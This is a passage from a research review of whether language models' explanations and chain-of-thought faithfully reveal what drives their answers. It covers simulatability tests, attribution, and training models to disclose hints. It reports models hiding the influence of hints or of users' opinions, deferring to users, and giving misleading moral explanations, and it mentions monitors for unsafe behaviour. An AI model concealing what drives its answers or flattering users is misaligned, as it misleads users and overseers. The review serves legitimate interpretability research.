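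The experiment concerns post-hoc explanations from small models, but the standard applies more widely. The backwards reasoning that Lindsey and colleagues found meets it fairly well, because changing the user's number changed the result of the CoT to match. A general disturbance would not do that. CC-SHAP lacks a comparable control. To add one, researchers could also compare the answer's profile with the profile of an explanation for a different answer to the same question, and count only the difference between the two scores.

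The standard matters less for the detectors, because a monitor only needs a signal that predicts unfaithfulness in new CoTs, whether or not the model uses that signal. It would matter if someone cited the words that VERITAS extracts as the reason a CoT went wrong, because those words might be present in the model's internal states without having influenced the CoT.

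## Which explanation lets an observer predict the model

Tracing a model's computation can take hours for one short prompt. Most people who use a model simply want to know what it will do with the next input, and an explanation that reveals the model's reasons should help them predict that. Researchers can test whether it does without looking inside the model. They can use the same test for a CoT and for attribution scores, which makes it the most direct comparison of the two.

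### Predicting the answer to a second question

An observer, which may be a person or another language model, sees a question, the model's answer, and a second question, the counterfactual input. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second question, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. Counterfactual simulatability is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

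If an observer predicts 60 of the model's 100 answers correctly without explanations and 75 with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. The test uses a second question because an explanation often contains the answer to the first, which the observer could simply copy. Sun tests observers on the same inputs that were explained, and for this reason uses only input-feature explanations.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the counterfactual test to free-text explanations from language models. In its main example, GPT-4 answers that bacon sandwiches are hard to find in Casablanca, because few people in Morocco eat pork. This explanation is factually correct, but it misleads readers about the model. They would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

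Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of second questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's answer, excluding questions for which the explanation implies no answer. Generality is higher when the remaining questions are more varied. Precision was about 80% for yes/no questions, and CoT was not substantially better than post-hoc explanation. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about confusing a convincing explanation with a faithful one.

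The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. However, their observers always had the explanation, so these precision scores include whatever they could have guessed without it, which later studies subtract.

### Six explanations of the same answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested CoT and attribution side by side. They used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, some of which look answerable but are not. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the questions, or replied "NA" if they found no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini was the observer. The answers are free text, so a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer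 exactly after some format cleanup.

Hong and Roth computed the attributions with MExGen, which they used to explain the probability of the model's answer. MExGen alters the passage sentence by sentence, records how this probability changes, and scores each sentence with a variant of SHAP. It then repeats the process on the words of the highest-scoring sentence.

Observers cannot easily use a list of attribution scores, so Hong and Roth put the results into fixed wording, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. One version named the highest-scoring sentence, another the highest-scoring word, and a third both. In a fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the result as one fluent sentence. The models themselves wrote the other two explanations, a CoT and a post-hoc explanation of one to three sentences.

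The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points. The last column repeats the test for Llama with a different observer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, observer DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 24.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 14.7 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
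| Attribution in fluent wording | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Top word | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

Both observers predicted every model best when given its CoT. Length does not explain this, because Llama's CoTs averaged 31 words and the top-sentence explanations averaged 36. Seeing Llama's CoTs changed 332 of GPT-5-mini's predictions from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong.

Single words did not help observers predict the model. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, the top word was "Arthur", from the name of the engineer Arthur Woolf. That word could do well on a deletion test, but it gives an observer almost no help in predicting the model's answer to a different question.

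The top sentence did much better, partly because of the attribution method. When Hong and Roth replaced Llama's top sentence with a random one from the passage, the gain fell from 16.9 to 4.5 points. Adding the second and third most important sentences raised the average gain across the models from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

However, the result for attribution is fragile. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell by more than three quarters, while the gain from CoT fell by only a quarter. With GPT-5-mini, naming the top word as well as the top sentence cut Llama's gain almost in half, although the observer still had the whole sentence. This suggests that the observer was probably reacting to the wording as well as to the information.

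The fluent versions are also puzzling because they describe the same sentence but barely helped. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency matters less than information, and the steam engine example suggests which information matters. In the original sentence, Woolf invents a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patents his engine in 1805. The rewritten version keeps the patent, which answers the first question, but drops the method and the earlier date, which might have answered a second one.

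This points to a possible flaw in the experiment. Hong and Roth describe an observer that is given the passage, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini had to work without the passage, an explanation could help by quoting it. That would account for why a whole sentence helped, a random one helped a little and a single word didn't help. Part of the gain would then measure how much of the passage an explanation conveys, rather than how much it reveals about the model.

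Much of the value of CoT may lie in showing whether a passage supports an answer. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicts that the model will answer 1890. After reading in the CoT that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the observer correctly predicts "NA". For Llama, the two observers agreed on whether the model would reply "NA" 77% of the time when they had the CoT, and at most 48% of the time with any other explanation.

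### Another model's reasoning helps almost as much

Hong and Roth tested whether a model's CoT contains information specific to that model. They gave the observer one model's CoT and asked it to predict another model's outputs. Llama's CoTs raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of a model's own CoT, because Mistral was harder to predict whichever CoT the observer had. A fairer comparison holds the predicted model constant. When the observer predicted Llama, Llama's own CoTs gave a gain of 24.0 points, Qwen's gave 22.8 and Mistral's gave 19.0. When the observer predicted Qwen, Qwen's own CoTs gave a gain of 22.3 points and Mistral's gave 21.8. On a looser measure that gives credit for partly matching answers, the observer predicted Qwen slightly better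 with Mistral's CoTs than with Qwen's own.

So most of the gain from CoT on these questions comes from information about the task. A CoT that picks out the relevant facts helps an observer work out the right answer, which any model that usually reads the passage correctly will probably give. Hong and Roth also conclude that task information contributes more than model-specific information. They did not run the same swap on the attributions, so the top sentence for Llama might help an observer predict Mistral just as well.

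The researchers also ran a check in which an explanation could not reveal the answer to the second question. They trained a small "student" model to imitate each original model's answers, with or without that model's explanations as extra training material, and then tested the student on new questions without explanations. Training on CoTs raised the student's agreement with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Post-hoc explanations raised it by 0.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. The top sentences made almost no difference for any of the three models, with changes between −1.0 and 0.2 points.

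Hong and Roth think the CoT result is hard to explain by leaked answers alone, and that seems right. But practice with step-by-step reasoning could also make the small student model better at understanding text, so that it would agree with Llama more often without learning anything specific to Llama. Training the student on a different model's CoTs would have tested whether the higher agreement depends on learning something specific to Llama.

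### Patients and employees who differ in a few details

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues chose second questions that test an explanation more directly. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. They then asked 18 models for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. The second question described a similar case, usually another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. If the explanation is that a patient's age decided the answer, an observer can check it against the model's answer for a patient of another age.

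Using real records keeps the second question realistic, whereas an automatic edit might produce a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Using real records also avoids the unnatural texts that deletion tests produce. Mayne and colleagues prefer this approach to planted hints because newer models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to study.

They averaged the predictions of five observer models over 7,000 pairs. An observer that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

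normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The normalised gain is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%, so they removed about a third of the observers' errors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
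| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Randomness in a model's answers limits the possible gain, so for Qwen 3 32B, even an observer that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach only about 78%.

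The averages do not show that all five observers predicted the wrong answer for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a self-driving car should hit a barrier and kill the four men inside or swerve and kill four women on a crossing. It chose the barrier, explaining that a car should not swerve into people. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made the observers considerably worse at predicting its answers.

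Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations between models from different families that had given the same answer. The advantage of self-explanations mentioned earlier appeared in all five families. The next table compares their results with those of Hong and Roth. The last column shows the share of the gain that remained after the swap.

| Predicted model or family | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from other models' explanations | Share remaining |
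|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (exact match) | 24.0 | 20.9 | 87% |
| Mistral 7B (exact match) | 18.4 | 16.9 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (exact match) | 22.3 | 21.0 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 (normalised) | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 (normalised) | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95% |
| GPT-5 (normalised) | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 (normalised) | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 (normalised) | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92% |

In both studies, about nine tenths of the gain in predicting the model remained when the explanation came from a different source. Mayne and colleagues stress that the model's own explanation still has an advantage, which they take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Hong and Roth instead stress that most of the gain doesn't depend on whose explanation it is.

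That does not make nine tenths of each explanation false or irrelevant to the model. If GPT-5.2 and Claude both give weight to an employee's salary, an explanation that mentions salary is true of both. On SQuAD, the models probably share the right answer, which is in the passage. On the patient and employee records, they more likely share tendencies in judgement. The models were right only 39% to 67% of the time on average, so an observer could not have predicted them well just by knowing the correct answers.

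The remaining tenth is the best evidence in these studies that a model can report something about itself that an outsider would miss. Some of that tenth could come from the model reading its own CoT before writing the explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no such CoT, also had a 1.7-point advantage.

### Why chain of thought came first in one study and second in the other

Most of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were written for the user. When they gave observers the Qwen 3 models' raw CoT instead, the normalised gain was consistently lower. Hong and Roth found the opposite: CoT did far better than post-hoc explanation. The results are compatible because the studies compared different texts and asked observers for different things.

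Hong and Roth prompted non-reasoning models to cite evidence from the passage in concise steps, and the CoTs were about 30 words long. The Qwen 3 CoTs averaged 722 words, so an observer had to find the important parts, while the explanations to users averaged 135 words. The prompt for these user-facing explanations asked how each piece of information had influenced the decision and requested a list of the most important factors, which the observers also received. Hong and Roth's post-hoc prompt asked only why the answer followed from the passage.

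The observers also needed different information. On SQuAD, the second question asks about another fact, so seeing more of the passage helps. With the patient and employee records, the observer already has every fact and needs to know how much each one affects the model's prediction. A list of factors is close to ideal for that, while a CoT that quotes evidence would add little.

Other studies suggest that writing the explanation before the answer is not an advantage in itself. Chen and colleagues found little difference, as did Hong and Roth (2026) in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study with yes/no questions that require general knowledge. With the weaker of two model observers, the average gain was 30.2 points for CoT and 31.5 for post-hoc explanation. With the stronger one, it was 14.9 and 15.6. Explanations also helped the human participants,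 who had to predict the answers of a "robot".

The large gaps in the SQuAD table are weaker evidence for choosing between CoT and attribution than they appear, because they come from one dataset, one attribution method and small models. Mayne and colleagues did not test attribution, but their records would suit it well, since a score for each feature is what an observer needs when one or two features change. SHAP might do much better on those records than it did on SQuAD, although the impossibility theorems are a reason to doubt it, because a score can fail to show what happens when a feature changes.

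### Observers that solve the task themselves

Nearly all of these results depend on language models as observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that such an observer may hardly use the explanation. They call this the shortcut hypothesis. For example, an observer asked how a classifier will label a film review can judge whether the review is positive without using the explanation.

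In their experiments, an observer saw 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means an observer that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet observers given the class names but no examples or explanations scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Models evidently make some of the same mistakes, so an observer can predict some errors without knowing anything about the classifier.

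Explanations did little to help observers predict the model. Attributions improved predictions by a statistically significant amount for only one of four observers, and free-text rationales for none. With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, both made predictions worse. On a set of film reviews, observers gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanations they had, and so matched the classifier only about half the time. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where observers found it harder to work out the answer themselves.

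One possible remedy is to tell the observer not to solve the task. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts warn the observer in the prompt that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work. But when Poché and colleagues told observers to reproduce the classifier's output even where they disagreed with it, scores generally fell.

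Another remedy is to hide the class names, so the observer has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2". Poché and colleagues show that this creates a new shortcut. They made up an explanation consisting only of the predicted class's name, such as "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals which class the label stands for, and it beat every real explanation method of its kind.

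These experiments differ from the two main studies in ways that limit the objection. The observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A separate language model wrote the rationales, so they were not self-explanations. The observers also had to generalise from explanations of 20 unrelated texts, which is harder than using an explanation of a nearly identical case.

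A shortcut that the observer uses both with and without the explanation cannot produce a gain, because the subtraction removes its effect, but it can hide a real gain. An explanation that makes no difference may contain nothing useful, or the observer may have ignored it. *Would this change your answer?* found that ordinary models' explanations helped none of five observers on open-ended prompts, and this result is ambiguous in the same way.

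The objection is more serious for the SQuAD result, because there the explanation may make the shortcut easier. An observer that receives the relevant facts can answer the second question and assume that the model will give the same answer. This would raise the observer's accuracy, and the swap between models suggests that it accounts for most of the 24 points, and probably for much of the gain from the top sentence. The ranking of explanations on SQuAD is therefore better evidence of how much each helps an observer answer questions about a passage than of how much each reveals about the model.

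Mayne and colleagues' result is more convincing, since knowing the right answer was of limited use and an advantage remained after the swap. The size of the gain depends on the observer. The three smaller observers gained 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which already predicted better, gained about 5. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Part of the gain thus comes from correcting the observers' bias toward predicting change, which people may not share.

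How far these results apply to people is uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as much as the humans agreed with each other, but on the harder of the two tasks the humans agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing observers on more of a model's mistakes. A stricter test would use only cases where models give the same answer to the first question but different answers to the second. An observer who relied only on general knowledge of the task would then predict the same second answer for every model and be wrong about at least one. Mayne and colleagues give an example. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, GPT-5.2 mainly because she was new and Claude mainly because her salary was low for her age and education. In the second question, the employee had a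 higher degree and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it is still unknown how often explanations distinguish models this clearly.

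## Training models to report what changed their answers

Models often leave the cause of an answer out of their explanations, but training may be able to correct this. Ordinary training never compares an explanation with what the model does when the input changes. Researchers can automate this comparison by running the model on a prompt, removing or editing one part, running it again and recording whether the answer changed. They then train the model to give explanations that match the record.

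This training uses the same measurement as occlusion, but the result becomes a training label instead of a score for the user. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses deletion to find the most influential word in a text, then trains the model on an explanation that names this word. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward self-explanations that disclose inserted words or user opinions when these affected the decision.

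Such labels partly solve the problem that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because an experiment shows whether one possible cause affected the model's answer. The training must also discourage false reports. When told to look for hints, Mehta's models often reported ones that did not exist, and a model that learned only to mention hints more often would be no more informative.

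### Rewarding reasoning that reveals a hint

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts train the CoT itself. They add a hint to a question, collect the model's CoT and answer, and have a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would answer without the hint. A CoT counts as faithful if the simulator predicts correctly. Otherwise, the model rewrites its CoT to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful CoTs more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

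In one example, a user asks whether it was a big deal that a woman ate a donut her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers no, but it answers yes if the user gives no opinion. Before training, its CoT justifies the answer by calling the act minor and does not disclose that the user's opinion influenced it. After training, the CoT first argues that the act was inconsiderate, then states that the model will adjust its response to match the user's view. The answer is still no because the training method rewards the model for disclosing the influence but does not discourage it from deferring to the user.

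Hase and Potts score the simulator on hints with the G-mean:

G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) )

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator identifies. A simulator that never reports an influence has a recall of zero and so a G-mean of zero, even if most answers were not influenced. On natural language inference, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The main gain with hints is 35 points. Prompting for faithful reasoning, or even describing the test in the prompt, helped much less.

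On more general questions, the gain was only 2 points. For these, another model wrote a variant of the original question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least", and the simulator used the CoT for the original to predict the answer to the variant. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers and not from better CoTs. The 2 points are plain accuracy, so they are on a different scale from the 35, but the contrast is still large. A likely reason is that a hint is a single known cause, which a model can disclose in one sentence of its CoT, whereas the answer to a related question may depend on many factors.

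The training carried over to new kinds of hint and to other datasets, but it hardly helped with hints against an option, such as a code comment that marks an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between hints and general questions. The model seems to have learned to disclose a certain kind of influence rather than to describe its reasons in general.

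In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (late 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use a method that needs neither hints nor a simulator. They reward a CoT for making the model's output more predictable than other CoTs for the same prompt do. They found that this helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour, although a CoT can make an output predictable without stating its cause.

### Telling the user what the answer relied on

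A more faithful CoT does not help users who cannot see it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to end each visible response with a line that names any supplied information the answer relied on, or reads "none". This information might be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.

To label a case, the researchers ask the model the same question four more times without the information. Suppose a user suggests "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra". If the model gives that answer in at most one of the four extra runs, the suggestion counts as influential. If it gives that answer in three or four, the suggestion counts as non-influential, and the correct report is "none". The researchers drop cases with exactly two matches. A suggestion also counts as non-influential if the model did not follow it.

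Zhou and colleagues first tested eleven frontier models without training them. When a suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the models reported its influence in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

They then trained four open models on the models' own responses, correcting only the final line, in a method they call CREDIT. A model makes an omission when it fails to credit a suggestion that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it credits one that made no difference.

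| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never said that a suggestion had changed its answer. After training, its reports were right about six times in seven, whether or not the suggestion had mattered. When the researchers trained it on shuffled labels instead, its omission rate was 78% and its false-attribution rate 22%, no better than chance. So the model learned something from the labels, not just the format of the line. The test set is small, with about 30 to 95 cases per condition in which the suggestion changed the answer, but the improvement held on larger sets.

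A rule that needs no training, attributing the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match, has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the trained models on the test set. The rule works because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. But it cannot distinguish answers that the suggestion changed from answers the model would have given anyway, which is the main thing such a report could add. On answers that matched the suggestion, where the rule can only score 0.50, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77. That 0.77 is a better measure of what the model learned than its overall score of 0.86.

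Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, but this disclosure did not carry over to the final answer shown to the user. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found the same gap between reasoning and final answer in models without this training. CREDIT has a related flaw. When the trained model drafted its final line in its reasoning, the draft and the final line contradicted each other 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

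Training on several types of information improved reports about some types not included in the training. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose by 0.24 for answers in question metadata and by 0.11 for claims of expertise, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt. The model trained on user suggestions alone learned to report either the user or no source as the influence on its answers, and its balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

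The researchers also read 50 errors of each kind. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information that agreed with an answer it would have given anyway. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer it had taken from the suggestion as its own knowledge. A report of "none" is therefore weak evidence that an answer is independent, and anyone with a lot at stake should still rerun the question without the suggestion.

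### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Hints are convenient because experimenters already know which cause to look for. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, looks for causes that nobody planted. Its automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a strong model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in a new batch of responses. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the explanation. An investigation typically costs one or two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

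In one conversation, a user asks Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contains the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had relied on the original names, which suggest the limits of a range, instead of the arithmetic.

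The agent also renamed one parameter at a time:

| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

These figures resemble the "not bad" example. Renaming `max` alone removes 70 percentage points of error and renaming `min` alone removes 80, but renaming both removes only 84, so occlusion would count most of the effect twice. Shapley values calculated from the table would give `max` 37 points and `min` 47, without showing that the names cause the error mainly in combination. The agent's written explanation includes this interaction, along with the causes that the agent ruled out. The error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script, and a comment explaining the parameters reduced it only to 73%.

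With a reasoning model, the system can compare a measured cause of an answer with the cause given in the CoT. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it every time, and its CoT described the show as a big hit. After the show was moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position mattered far more than the CoT suggested.

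Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each result into a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had selected each of them as worth testing.

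### Reading activations did not help

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels, much like those in attribution graphs. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, and could call one of the tools up to five times before estimating the probability that the claim was true.

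The table shows how often the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

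No tool led to better predictions than the transcript alone, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did matter, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only three.

The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma entered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that the default had not mattered. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer, that the default had mattered.

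The researchers did not test feature attribution, so this result is not evidence against it. None of the three tools scores input words by their effect on the output. The rules also excluded any method that queries the model with changed inputs, such as occlusion, LIME or SHAP. The right answer to each claim is the result of changing the input, so a predictor that could do this could get the answer without predicting it. Activation patching was excluded on similar grounds. Someone who has access to the model and a particular cause in mind is better off changing the input and observing the result.

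The three tools had helped in earlier tests in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual goal. In those tests, a concept that appeared in the activations but not in the prompt revealed what the model was hiding. In ordinary conversations, the cause is already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

### Training on the results of edits

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations. Self-investigation matters because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to run the investigations.

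Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they had not seen, including some from an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not covered. This transfer was broader than Hase and Potts found, probably because the training data contained thousands of different causes.

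The improvement on hints was uneven. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that its answer to a moral question depended on the user's stated opinion. After training, it did so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was not. On exam questions with hints, it reported the hint's influence in 83% of the cases where the hint had mattered, but still did so in 53% of those where it had not. On the moral questions, the larger model never reported the influence of the user's opinion before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

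These are answers to yes/no questions, which a user can ask only after thinking of a possible cause. A user with no cause in mind needs an open-ended explanation, and training on those gave mixed results. The larger model became somewhat better at naming a hint as the reason for its answer (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the model but made strong observers' predictions worse. The models had learned to propose specific causes confidently, and many of these were wrong. This is a serious drawback because a specific explanation looks more testable than a vague one, but few readers will test it.

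### Self-access or learned regularities

A trained model might correctly report what changed its answers because it uses information about its own internal processes, or because it has learned from thousands of examples which kinds of edit usually change a model's answer. Another model could learn the same patterns from those examples. Researchers therefore train the target model and another model on identical data about the target, then check whether the target reports the causes more accurately.

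In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change if someone removed a hint or replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
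|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made the largest difference, but Qwen still led by 25 points on hints. In a third task, models described what activates particular features inside a target model, Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as the target itself, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. When Li and colleagues first aligned the larger model's internal representations with the target's, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, close to the target's 76.2. Models therefore do better at this task when they are similar to the target, which also explains why the target does well at describing its own features.

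Other studies found no such advantage. Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on their claims with nearly the same pair of models, and the outsider did as well as the target in both directions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and concluded that success depends at least as much on general ability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studied how models describe their own tendencies, and found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did, and calls the overall evidence mixed.

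*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models trained to explain themselves do more than imitate their training labels. This training also changes a model's behaviour slightly, so labels collected beforehand become out of date. A model that had only memorised patterns in the labels would keep describing its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues added a penalty to keep the behaviour close to the original, then examined the cases where it still changed. In these cases, the explanations matched the new behaviour rather than the old labels 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

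Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions in the model, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation reuses much of the computation that produces the answer.

A model can reuse that computation without observing its own reasoning. When someone asks whether a hint mattered, the original question is still in the prompt, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint. Qwen's attempt will match Qwen's behaviour more often than Llama's attempt will, and it will change if Qwen's behaviour changes. This would account for most of the findings on hints. It may also help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage, since a model cannot rewrite a long response internally before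 answering yes or no. They suggest other reasons, including that the effect is fragile and that a wider range of tasks may need more training data.

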